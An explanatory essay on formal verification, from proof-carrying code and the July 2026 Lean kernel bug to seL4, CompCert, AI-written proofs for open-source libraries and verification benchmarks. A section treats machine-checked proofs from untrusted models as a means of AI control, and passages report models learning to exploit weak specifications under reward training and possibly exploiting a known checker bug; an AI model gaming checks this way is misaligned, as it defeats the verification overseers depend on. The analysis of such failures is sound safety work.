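The generator works backwards from the last line. Line 6 writes to the address in *r1*, so that address must be writable. Line 5 skips the write when *r2* is zero, so the condition becomes "if *r2* is not zero, *r1* is writable". Line 3 requires *r1* − 8 to be readable, and line 2 requires the same of *r0* + 8. Line 1 sets *r1* to *r0* + 8, so the generator puts *r0* + 8 wherever *r1* appears. The author then has to prove, for the starting value of *r0*, that:

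- *r0* + 8 is readable;
- *r0* + 8 − 8 is readable;
- if the word at *r0* + 8 − 8 is not zero, *r0* + 8 is writable.

The precondition guarantees all of this with *r0* in place of *r0* + 8 − 8, so the proof only has to show that *r0* + 8 − 8 equals *r0*. Showing this requires a rule, because the processor's arithmetic wraps around at 2⁶⁴. The equation holds only if *r0* is a number that fits in a register, which the precondition also guarantees.

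The recipient itself runs the generator on the code it received and tests whether the enclosed proof proves the resulting formula. Altered code will usually produce a different formula, which the proof will no longer prove. If someone has altered both the code and the proof and the test still succeeds, the new code is also safe. Once the test succeeds, the program can run at full speed with no further checks.

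For a program with a loop, the program's author must also supply an invariant. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) gives the example of a loop that adds up the numbers in a list. Its invariant is that one register holds a valid list and another holds an integer. The formula then requires that the invariant is true when the loop starts and that every pass preserves it. Necula describes finding good enough invariants as very difficult in general, and as the main reason proofs are hard to produce.

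### Finding a proof and checking one

Necula and Lee wrote four network filters, programs of 8 to 47 instructions that decide which incoming packets an application receives. Their theorem prover, which they admitted was a toy, took 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof when it needed no human help. The proof checker, about five pages of C code, took 0.78 to 2.35 milliseconds. The filters ran about ten times as fast as equivalent ones for the BSD Packet Filter (the forerunner of eBPF), which checks each memory access as the program runs.

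Rice's theorem does not rule out such a checker, because the checker only has to decide whether a given text is a valid proof of a given formula, not whether a program is safe. It tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by a published rule, and because the text is finite, the test always ends. Someone who submits HaltHarm(*T*, *I*), the program that does harm once *T* halts, has to supply a proof that *T* never halts, and the recipient refuses the program without one.

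Finding a proof can be arbitrarily hard. We could try every text in order of length, but for a program with no proof this search would never end, and no formula can give a length at which it is safe to give up. Suppose a formula did give a maximum length for each program, so that every program that can be proved safe had a proof within its maximum. We could then write a program *d* that has access to its own text and tries every proof up to its own maximum. If *d* finds a proof that *d* is safe, it calls HarmHumans. Otherwise it stops. If the proof rules are sound, *d* cannot find such a proof, because it would then do harm despite being proved safe. It therefore stops harmlessly after finitely many steps, and a record of those steps is a proof that *d* is safe. So *d* can be proved safe but has no proof within its maximum length, which contradicts the assumption.

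A recipient with limited time will therefore refuse some safe programs because their proofs are too long, as well as safe programs that have no proof. Programmers can often avoid a refusal by changing the program. For example, Necula notes that inserting a test before an array access makes the proof easy.

The array position (*r* × *r*) AND 3, which a range checker rejects, needs no such test. The author proves that the result is 0 or 1 by treating even and odd *r* separately, as in the previous section. On a 64-bit processor the proof needs one extra line, because *r* × *r* wraps around at 2⁶⁴. Wrapping around subtracts a multiple of 4, so the remainder after division by 4 stays the same.

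In November 2025, Linux developers received a proposal for this kind of cooperation, titled *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*. When the range analysis gets stuck, the eBPF checker would work out a condition that would let the analysis continue, and send that condition to an ordinary program outside the operating system's core. That program would search for a proof, and the core would check it and resume the analysis. Hao Sun of ETH Zurich had outlined the approach in a 2024 talk and said that checking takes time proportional to the length of the proof.

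### Proofs written by an untrusted model

The check does not depend on who wrote the proof, so an untrusted AI system can write it. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro base a plan for controlling advanced AI on this. A powerful AI would search for a proof that a system meets its specification. People would need to understand only the specification and the proof checker, which Tegmark and Omohundro think could be a few hundred lines long.

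Language models already write proofs that another program checks. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), an agent writes a proof for the proof checker Coq, receives the failing step if Coq rejects it, and tries again up to thirty times. The agent proved every statement the researchers gave it. Its failed attempts used computing time but could not make Coq accept a false statement.

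Requiring a proof with each program works only if the model cannot choose an easier statement to prove. *LARK* (2026), a system for verifying AI-written programs for graphics processors, fixes the theorem before the program exists. If an agent misunderstands the program, the proof fails. But an agent also translates each task's specification into formal language, and users have to trust this translation because the researchers test it but do not prove it correct.

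Interactive proofs give a similar but weaker assurance, since they leave a small probability of error. Carlson's *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (2021) proposes them for checking AI systems more powerful than the verifier. In one example, a prover claims to a colour-blind verifier that two wallets have different colours. The verifier hides the wallets, switches them or not at random, and asks which is which. If they are really the same colour, the prover can only guess, and is right *k* times in a row with probability 2⁻ᵏ. After 20 rounds this is below one in a million. Using such a method for safety requires expressing safety in a form that a protocol can test, and Carlson accepts that the field has no precise definition of safety.

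### What has to be trusted

The trusted base of a guarantee is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. In proof-carrying code, it includes the proof checker, the proof rules, the description of the processor and the condition generator. One later version of Necula's system had about 26,000 lines of trusted code, 23,000 of them in the generator. An error in the generator could lead the recipient to check a valid proof of the wrong formula. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2003) describes a system with fewer than 2,700 trusted lines. It is part of a line of work that removes the generator by describing the processor in the logic itself, so that program authors prove safety directly from that description.

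Proof assistants, the software in which people and models write formal proofs, also try to keep the trusted part small. Lean has an editor interface, tools that search for proofs, and a language for writing more such tools. They all produce proofs in one basic notation, which a component called the kernel (unrelated to an operating system's kernel) checks. In the interview *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says that one needs to trust only the kernel to trust a result. If a search tool has a bug, the kernel should reject any wrong proofs it produces.

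### The Lean bug of July 2026

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. Lean's kernel accepted it, although it was invalid. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) traces the error to how the kernel handled certain data types.

Lean users can define types nested inside other types, such as a tree that stores its branches in a list. To process such a definition, the kernel builds an auxiliary type. If a parameter did not appear in any of the type's fields, the auxiliary type omitted it, so the kernel never checked what the user had supplied for it. Kumar's proof put an invalid expression there and could then derive False, a statement that has no valid proof and from which every other statement follows.

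Lean's normal interface would have caught the invalid expression, but users can write programs that send definitions straight to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting such programs. De Moura replied that an attacker could write the compiled proof files directly, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions by itself.

Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it on 28 July. The developers pushed a fix an hour later and released corrected versions. They also added tests based on the exploit and made the kernel's checks on nested types stricter.

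A second checker, nanoda, had also accepted the disproof. Chris Bailey wrote it independently in another programming language so that it would be unlikely to share the kernel's bugs, and it did check the place that the kernel skipped. But Kumar used a week-old version with an unrelated bug that made it accept the invalid expression. The developers had since fixed that bug. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

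Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks Lean's kernel contains too much. Paulson (2026) explains in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that Isabelle constructs its data types outside the kernel from a few basic axioms, so a mistake in the construction cannot produce a contradiction. He also knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura reported several such cases. A cybersecurity model from OpenAI had found more bugs in Lean's kernel, and the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. The bugs came from a deliberate search, not from proofs in ordinary use, but they show that a second checker can help. They do not affect Paulson's argument for a smaller kernel.

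Lean's developers have since added checkers that are themselves proved correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude, heavily supervised by Joachim Breitner, wrote one called con-leche and proved that it can never accept a proof of False, provided that the underlying set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked this proof, so con-leche is not completely independent of that kernel. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also have bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler, and to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. Users can now check a proof with both versions.

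*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that people used con-leche to check the Riemann hypothesis proof in November. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. But models have made such bugs easier to find, so a checker that receives proofs from untrusted models has to withstand deliberate attacks.

Bugs outside the kernel's logic can also make a proof checker accept a bad proof. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows Lean marking a nonsensical proof as correct because of a bug in a function that extracts part of a text.

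### Tests for a proof that "is checked in Lean"

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by a model, many of them with Lean code. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, sets out four questions to ask about AI-written code of this kind:

1. Does the formal statement match the claim in ordinary language?
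2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the stated axioms?
4. Does a second kernel accept it?

The post illustrates the first question with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so the statement is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A Lean expert would see this at once, but other statements depend on far more code. A formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that come with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did.

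Compiling can be difficult too. The post's author ran out of memory trying to compile Anthropic's 13 million lines of Lean code proving Fermat's Last Theorem, and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores. The author had first put the code in a sandbox, because AI-generated code could in theory delete files. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* adds that the build must include the file with the main theorem, since Lean doesn't check files the build leaves out.

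The question about axioms matters because Lean users can add their own. Someone who adds the desired theorem as an axiom can then "prove" it in one line. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, which reveals the added one.

Lean's reference manual recommends a tool called comparator for checking proofs that may be malicious. The user writes the statement to be proved in a trusted file. Comparator compiles the submitted proof in a sandbox, replays it with the kernel outside the sandbox, and tests whether it proves the trusted statement. Users also give comparator a list of permitted axioms and can have nanoda check the proof too. The Lean release notes (2026) warn that the July bug could get past comparator, so these tools also need to be up to date.

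Nobody can fully automate the first question, because one side of the comparison is in ordinary language. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how the website applied the four questions to its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but two files no longer compiled with the newest version of Lean, and thirteen statements on the site were stronger than what the files proved.

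## Proving that one particular program is correct

To prove a program correct, its author first states what must be true when it starts (the precondition) and what must be true when it finishes (the postcondition). *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) traces the method to the 1960s, when Tony Hoare, Edsger Dijkstra and others devised rules of logic for programs. In Hoare's notation, {*P*} *C* {*Q*} means that if the precondition *P* holds when the program *C* starts, and *C* finishes, then the postcondition *Q* holds. Showing that *C* finishes takes a separate argument.

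### Binary search

Binary search finds where a number belongs in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part of the list that it still has to search:

```
find(a, n, x):
1   lo = 0
2   hi = n
3   while lo < hi:
4       mid = (lo + hi) / 2
5       if a[mid] < x:
6           lo = mid + 1
7       else:
8           hi = mid
9   return lo
```

The list *a* holds *n* numbers at positions 0 to *n* − 1, and the division on line 4 rounds down. The precondition is that the numbers are in ascending order. The postcondition is that every number before the returned position is less than *x*, and every number from that position on is at least *x*.

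The number of passes through the loop depends on *n*, so a proof for every list can't go through them one at a time. It uses a loop invariant instead, which here has three parts:

- 0 ≤ *lo* ≤ *hi* ≤ *n*;
- every number before position *lo* is less than *x*;
- every number at position *hi* or later is at least *x*.

At the start, *lo* is 0 and *hi* is *n*, so there are no numbers before *lo* or from *hi* on, and the invariant holds. Suppose it holds at the beginning of a pass. Since *lo* is less than *hi*, the midpoint satisfies *lo* ≤ *mid* < *hi*, so *a*[*mid*] exists. If *a*[*mid*] is less than *x*, so is everything before it, because the list is sorted, and the program can set *lo* to *mid* + 1. If *a*[*mid*] is at least *x*, so is everything after it, and the program can set *hi* to *mid*. In both cases the invariant still holds after the pass. When the loop ends, *lo* is no longer less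 than *hi*, so the two are equal, and the invariant implies the postcondition.

To prove that the loop ends, the programmer supplies a termination measure, a whole number that never drops below zero and shrinks on every pass. For this loop it is *hi* − *lo*, since line 6 always raises *lo* and line 8 always lowers *hi*. If the programmer writes `lo = mid` on line 6 by mistake, the invariant still holds after every pass. But when *lo* is 3 and *hi* is 4, *mid* is 3, so line 6 leaves *lo* unchanged and the program loops forever. Anyone trying to prove this program correct would be unable to show that the measure shrinks.

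The program as printed has a subtler bug. The claim that *lo* ≤ *mid* < *hi* is true for ordinary whole numbers, but computers usually store them in a fixed number of bits. A signed 32-bit number can't exceed 2,147,483,647, and in a language such as Java a larger sum wraps around and becomes negative. Take a list of 2 billion numbers, with *x* close to the end. The first pass sets *lo* to 1,000,000,001. On the second pass *lo* + *hi* should be 3,000,000,001, but it wraps around to −1,294,967,295. The midpoint becomes about −647 million, and the program tries to read outside the list on line 5.

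A proof that uses the machine's arithmetic fails at line 4, where it has to show that *lo* + *hi* is at most 2³¹ − 1. The invariant and the loop test guarantee only that *lo* < *hi* ≤ *n*, so the sum could be as large as 2*n* − 1. This fits only if *n* is at most 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, and the precondition sets no such limit. The programmer can add the limit to the precondition or rewrite the line as `mid = lo + (hi - lo) / 2`. Then *hi* − *lo* is at most *n* and the result is always below *hi*, so no step can overflow.

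Joshua Bloch reported in 2006 that the binary search he wrote for Java's standard library had contained this bug for about nine years. The version in Jon Bentley's book *Programming Pearls*, which Bentley had tested and argued to be correct, had the same bug. Tests on lists of ordinary size never trigger it, and it is easy to miss in a proof on paper that treats the variables as ordinary whole numbers. Machine-checking the proof exposes the bug if the model of arithmetic includes overflow.

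Programmers can write such proofs step by step in a proof assistant such as Lean or Coq (now called Rocq). They can also use languages such as Dafny, or Verus for Rust code, which pass the routine steps to an automatic solver. As Tan explains, this makes proofs quicker to write but limits what they can express. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) includes a Verus program that runs two binary searches to find the first and last positions of a number. The program marks its preconditions with `requires`, its postconditions with `ensures`, its invariants with `invariant` and its termination measure, again *hi* − *lo*, with `decreases`. It uses the safe formula for the midpoint, even though its precondition limits the list to 100,000 numbers, too few for the simple sum to overflow.

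In these languages too, people often have to write the invariants themselves. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) describes this as a barrier to wider use, because most developers have never studied the logic involved, and proposes that language models write the invariants instead.

### Refinement and the seL4 kernel

The postcondition of binary search fits in one sentence, but an operating system's core handles many kinds of request, each with many possible effects. For software like this, engineers write a simpler description of the whole system's behaviour, called a model, and prove that the code does only what the model allows. Specialists call this refinement.

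Suppose that an operating system has 64 priority levels, numbered 0 to 63, and must track which of them have a program waiting. The model uses a set *S* of level numbers, and the C code uses a 64-bit number *w*. The proof's author defines *S* and *w* as corresponding when bit *i* of *w* is 1 if and only if *i* is in *S*. When a program starts waiting at level *i*, the model adds *i* to *S*, and the code sets bit *i* of *w* to 1. The author must prove that if *S* and *w* correspond before this step, they also correspond after it.

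A programmer might write the new bit as `1 << i`, meaning a 1 shifted left by *i* places. On most machines, C treats that 1 as a signed 32-bit number, so the shift has no defined result when *i* is 31 or more. The proof works for levels 0 to 30 and fails for the rest. If the programmer uses an unsigned 64-bit 1 instead, the proof works for every level.

Once engineers have proved that the code and the model correspond at the start, and that each step of the code matches a step the model allows, they know that every run of the code matches a run of the model. They can then prove further properties about the model, where they deal with sets instead of bits and memory addresses, and transfer the results to the code.

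The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is a small operating system core that does little more than manage memory, choose which program runs next and pass messages between programs. Researchers in Australia finished the first proof in 2009, using the proof assistant Isabelle. They proved that the C code does only what an abstract model of the kernel allows, using a more detailed model as an intermediate step. For example, the abstract model allows the kernel to run any program that is ready, and the C code chooses among them by priority. We therefore can't work out which program will run first from the abstract model alone.

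The proof rules out errors such as crashes, buffer overflows and the use of invalid memory addresses in the C code, because the model has no such behaviour. The 2009 version assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the startup code and a few hundred lines of assembly code were correct. Researchers later extended the proof to the compiled machine code and proved that the kernel stops programs from reading or changing each other's data without permission.

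*AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the kernel has 8,700 lines of C, the proof has 200,000 lines, and the effort took 20 person-years. That is about 23 lines of proof and half a working day for each line of code.

### CompCert and the HACMS helicopter

A compiler can introduce errors into a correct program. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts CompCert, a C compiler verified in Coq, among the first major successes in verifying large software. CompCert's main theorem is also about refinement, with the source program as the model. If the C standard defines what the source program does, the compiled program does only what the source program allows. According to Dafny, the proofs are eight times as long as the compiler.

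Researchers at the University of Utah tested CompCert and other compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, compiles each one with several compilers and compares the outputs of the compiled programs. If the outputs differ, at least one compiler has made a mistake. By 2011 Csmith had found more than 325 previously unknown bugs in compilers, including the widely used GCC and LLVM. The bugs it found in CompCert were all in parts that the proof did not cover, such as an early stage that simplified the source code. About six processor-years of testing found no case where the proved part generated wrong code. Random tests can't rule out such a case, but the same tests found cases of wrong code in every other compiler the researchers tried.

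The US defence research agency DARPA tested verified software against human attackers. Its HACMS programme (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) began in 2012, and its test vehicles included a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot. A red team, meaning experts hired to attack the system, easily took over the original quadcopter. Researchers then rebuilt the vehicles' critical software. On the helicopter, they used seL4 to separate the software needed for flight from a Linux system that did less critical work. They gave the red team control of the Linux system and six weeks to get further. The attackers could crash Linux but could not break out of it or interfere with the flight.

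Nobody had proved anything about the helicopter's Linux system. The result depended on a proof about a small kernel and on a design that used the kernel to separate Linux from everything dangerous. Six weeks of failed attacks are weaker evidence than a proof, but they test some of the proof's assumptions, such as those about the hardware.

Proving a program correct has been rare because it takes so much work. Tan reports that published projects often need 3 to 10 lines of proof per line of code, and that large ones often take years of expert effort. Engineers have therefore mostly verified a few critical components, such as kernels, compilers and cryptography, and left the software around them unproved. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected language models to change this by greatly reducing the effort of writing proofs. He would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have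 people review it.

### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic's security researchers and the verification company Theorem published a much larger project. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

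All the libraries are part of OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzzing open-source software. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. For each part of a library they want to test, developers write an entry point for the fuzzer, which is a small program that takes an arbitrary string of bytes and passes it to the library's functions. The entry point may also contain assertions, which stop the program if a given condition is false.

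Anthropic and Theorem turned fuzz tests into theorems. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorem for each entry point is that the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. Claude proved this for 239 entry points in a few weeks. Taken literally, the theorem also rules out endless loops, because a program stuck in one never exits.

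There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million possible inputs under 64 MB. A fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of them, while a proof covers them all, just as the invariant for binary search covers every sorted list.

Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checked them. The theorems are about machine code for RISC-V, a processor design with a comparatively simple set of instructions. They rely on a mathematical model of the processor and of how Linux responds to the program. The model gives the program a fixed amount of memory. It also assumes that the program runs as a single thread, doing one thing at a time, and that one file contains all the library code the program uses.

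Smith (2026) gives the total length of the proofs in the title, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report on the project, adds that a program of 18,000 RISC-V instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or around 33 lines per instruction. The proof of seL4 has 23 lines per line of C, and one line of C usually becomes several instructions, so Claude's proofs are much longer for the amount of code they cover. Claude wrote the proofs and Rocq checks them, so their length matters much less than it would if people had to write or read them.

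OpenNET reports that Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. They included a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, and errors in program logic. In a proof, a bug like this appears as a statement that nobody can prove, like the limit on *lo* + *hi* in binary search. A fuzzer finds the same bug only if it generates an input that triggers it.

When Claude had to change a library to make the proof possible, the theorem applies only to the changed version, so people who use the old release don't get the guarantee. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing proofs for the entry points that needed no changes, along with previously unpublished trusted components, and has invited others to check the work. It is also publishing the specifications of entry points that Claude could not prove. The figure of 239 is therefore a count of successes,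 not a success rate.

An application may call a library in ways that the fuzz test does not, and the proof doesn't cover those calls. OpenNET also lists multithreading, libraries loaded while a program runs, and hardware faults as sources of error outside the model. A program that satisfies the theorem can still give wrong answers if no assertion in the test would catch them.

Two smaller experiments in the same project proved more than the absence of crashes. Claude proved that the zlib compression code in the Linux kernel conforms to RFC 1950, the standard for the zlib data format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language in Rust, and used Verus to prove that the interpreter follows the semantics of CPython, the standard version of Python. The proof relies on a formal description of those semantics, which could be wrong. The researchers therefore also compared the interpreter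 with CPython on more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs. The two agreed on 99.95 per cent of them, and the remaining 850 or so involved known edge cases.

### Signal and x86 programs

Soon afterwards, researchers at Google used AI to prove more demanding properties of libsignal, a widely used library (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026, *AlphaProof Code*). Libsignal is the reference implementation of the protocol that encrypts messages in the Signal app. One property is forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals a user's current keys still can't read earlier messages. Another is post-compromise security, which means that later messages can become secret again after a break-in.

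A no-crash theorem has almost the same form for every program, but these properties are specific to Signal, so an agent guided by people wrote the specifications in Lean. Other agents then searched for proofs without human help, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the approved specification. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and rules for the processor. People have to trust those 26,000 lines, which make up 0.4 per cent of the total.

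Chaudhuri and colleagues say their proofs are the first to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. Cryptographers had long proved properties of protocols on paper, but a mistake in the code can make an implementation of a sound protocol insecure. The proofs cover machine code for AArch64, the 64-bit instruction set of the ARM processors in nearly all smartphones.

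The libraries in Anthropic's project usually run on ARM or x86 processors rather than RISC-V, and a compiler produces different machine code for each. A proof about the RISC-V version therefore doesn't automatically apply to the other versions. The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 have taken a step towards closing this gap by publishing a machine-checked proof about a Linux process that runs a complete x86 program, including the parts it uses of glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems (Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). They believe the proof is the first of its kind.

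Leip accepts that x86 is notably harder to model than RISC-V, but points out that it is much more common. He works on machine code because the proof then doesn't depend on the compiler being free of bugs, which makes the trusted base smaller, and because the same method works for programs in any language. CompCert had solved the problem of compiler bugs by proving the compiler correct, but this helps only people who compile with CompCert.

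### Benchmarks of verified code

Models do much worse on some benchmarks than one might expect from these projects. In the 2025 vericoding benchmark, models were given formal specifications and had to write code and prove that it met them. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. Dafny and Verus have solvers that fill in routine proof steps, while in Lean the model must write more of the proof itself. The tasks also differed between languages, so the rates aren't a direct comparison of the tools.

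Xie and colleagues published a harder test in May 2026. VeriContest has 1,006 problems from the programming competition sites LeetCode and Codeforces, to be solved in Rust and proved in Verus. They tested ten models, and GPT-5.5 did best:

| Task | GPT-5.5's success rate |
|---|---|
| Write code from a description in English | 97.51% |
| Write the formal specification | 57.16% |
| Write the proof | 13.82% |
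| Do all three for the same problem | 6.76% |

If success on the three tasks were independent, GPT-5.5 would complete all three about 7.7 per cent of the time (0.9751 × 0.5716 × 0.1382). The actual rate is slightly lower. Writing proofs is the model's main limitation, since even with perfect code and specifications it would succeed only about 14 per cent of the time.

The longest proof in the benchmark has 1,769 lines, and one problem needed 157 loop invariants. Yet Xie and colleagues built most of the benchmark with the help of an older model, GPT-5.3-Codex. They wrote the first 91 problems by hand and turned them into a collection of reusable lemmas, proof templates and examples. Using this collection, an agent then wrote specifications, code and proofs for further problems, and repaired its proofs when Verus rejected them. If the agent had not succeeded after 20 minutes, an expert gave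 it advice or finished the proof. The team dropped any problem that still had no proof after another 20 minutes.

The agent and the experts produced 915 verified problems in this way. The team discarded the failures, so there is no success rate to compare with GPT-5.5's 13.82 per cent. Still, the result shows that a weaker model with good examples, feedback from the checker and some expert help can write many proofs that a stronger model fails to write under test conditions.

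Tan measured part of this effect in Lean while keeping the model the same. On a pilot set of vericoding tasks, the model succeeded 46.2 per cent of the time when it only repaired its failed attempts. When a surrounding program split each proof into smaller goals, fed back Lean's error messages and revised the proof, the success rate was 69.2 per cent. On the VERINA benchmark, a similar setup solved 7 of 42 previously unsolved tasks. Results remained weak on Dalek-Bench, a set of tasks Tan drew from the verification of a real cryptography library.

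Benchmark scores can also mislead when the specifications are poor. Xie and colleagues tested their own postconditions with deliberately wrong outputs and found that 60 postconditions were incomplete, including one for the double binary search that accepted −9 and −8 as positions in a list. They corrected these before testing the models. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) found arguably wrong reference specifications in 80 of the 161 entries in CLEVER, an older Lean benchmark. When Tan trained models with the checker's verdict as the reward, their verified score in Dafny rose from 2.2 to 58.1 per cent, partly because they learned to exploit weak specifications. With the weakly specified tasks filtered out and several attempts allowed, training raised the rate from 9.7 to 31.1 per cent.

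Much of the gap between these rates and the Anthropic project's results comes from differences in the theorems. A VeriContest specification has to describe the right answer completely, and the proof has to show why a clever algorithm finds it. A no-crash theorem requires only that the program never does certain things. Existing fuzz tests also supplied the project's specifications, which removed the need to write them, a task that GPT-5.5 failed over 40 per cent of the time. But working on machine code makes the proofs harder, because compiled programs lack the types and variable names that help to explain source code.

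Claude also had weeks to work, could change the code when a proof failed, and was a later model than the ones in VeriContest. The Signal project suggests that the simpler theorems are not the whole explanation, since its agents proved properties far more complex than the absence of crashes. But people guided the writing of those specifications, and the project covered only one library. Neither project measured how often a model would succeed on a randomly chosen program, which a benchmark tries to estimate.

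## How a proved program can still fail

A proof about software shows that a mathematical model of the program and the machine that runs it meets a specification. The program can still do the wrong thing if the specification leaves out something its users wanted, if the real machine behaves differently from the model, or if code the proof doesn't cover has a fault. Proof checkers can have bugs too, as Lean's did in July 2026, but researchers looking for faults in proved software have mostly found them outside the proof checker.

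### Proofs of weak specifications

A verifier such as Dafny reports success once it has proved everything the program's author asked it to prove, which may be very little. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, had Claude Opus 4.7 solve programming tasks by writing Dafny code that a compiler then turned into Python, a method other researchers had published in 2025. They applied three successively stricter tests to the results:

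| Test | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny accepts the sample | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| An accepted sample has at least one postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| A postcondition refers to a condition defined in a separate specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The last two rows are percentages of the samples that Dafny accepted. On HumanEval, almost 95 per cent of those had no postcondition, so Dafny had proved properties such as termination but nothing about the answer. The prompt may explain much of this, because its example had no postcondition either. Most of the programs were still right, judging by the benchmark's basic tests, which 92.6 per cent of all the HumanEval samples passed.

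Vempaty and colleagues caution that a proof is not necessarily empty just because it doesn't refer to a separate specification. If a function should double *x*, its author can write the postcondition *r* = 2*x* directly in the code. This fully specifies the right answer but fails the third test. Conversely, a proof can pass that test and still be empty if its postcondition refers to a separately defined condition that is always true.

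The main example is a function that should return the largest number in a list. Suppose the separate specification defines a condition called MaxCorrect that requires only a result of at least 0. Dafny then accepts a program that always returns 0, because 0 ≥ 0, even though the correct result for [5, 3, 7] is 7.

The researchers also built their own system, VCG, which rejects any component that fails the third test, and used it to write Rust programs. On one benchmark, 124 of the 1,080 fully verified samples (11.48 per cent) failed hidden tests. On another, 229 of 1,545 (14.82 per cent) did. Weak specifications could have caused these failures, but so could mistakes in the translation to Rust or in the tests, and the figures do not distinguish between these causes.

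Impossible assumptions can also make a proof worthless. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a model that had to translate into Lean the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 5 × 9 = 45. The model declared *x* to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. The translated claim therefore has no counterexample, and Lean will accept a proof of it.

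Even a sensible specification may leave out the property that matters. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) reports on security software that AI agents wrote in SPARK, a language designed for verification. Automatic solvers proved nearly all of the 49,280 statements required for verification, and an agent proved the rest using the proof assistant Isabelle. Yet in the code for SSH, a protocol for secure remote logins, an agent had put two values in the wrong order when computing encryption keys. The proofs showed that this code had no run-time errors such as overflows, but they didn't cover the order of the values because nobody had specified it. A published standard gives the correct order, but nobody has written a comparable standard for harm to people, so guarantees about an AI system's effects in the world are harder to state.

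### Unproved code around a proved core

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. All three came with machine-checked proofs. The researchers found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
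|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi could crash when a request arrived in pieces |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out one request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |

The proofs seem to have prevented bugs in the protocols they covered, which are the rules by which the servers coordinate. The researchers found no protocol bugs, although they searched for them specifically and protocols are notoriously hard to implement. In four widely used systems without proofs, users and developers had reported 12 protocol bugs within a year.

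The connecting code failed because it relied on false assumptions about networks and disks. Chapar's algorithm, for example, depended on a reliable network, but its code sent updates by a method that can lose a message or deliver it twice. An old update that arrived a second time could overwrite a newer one. Verdi regularly saved a snapshot of its data but erased the old one before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash at that moment lost data.

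IronFleet's server ignored repeated requests, but its specification did not require it to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered server still passed verification. IronFleet's developers confirmed the result but did not consider it a bug, because their definition of consistency did not require each request to be carried out exactly once. Someone who assumed the usual definition could build a payment service on a verified server and charge customers twice.

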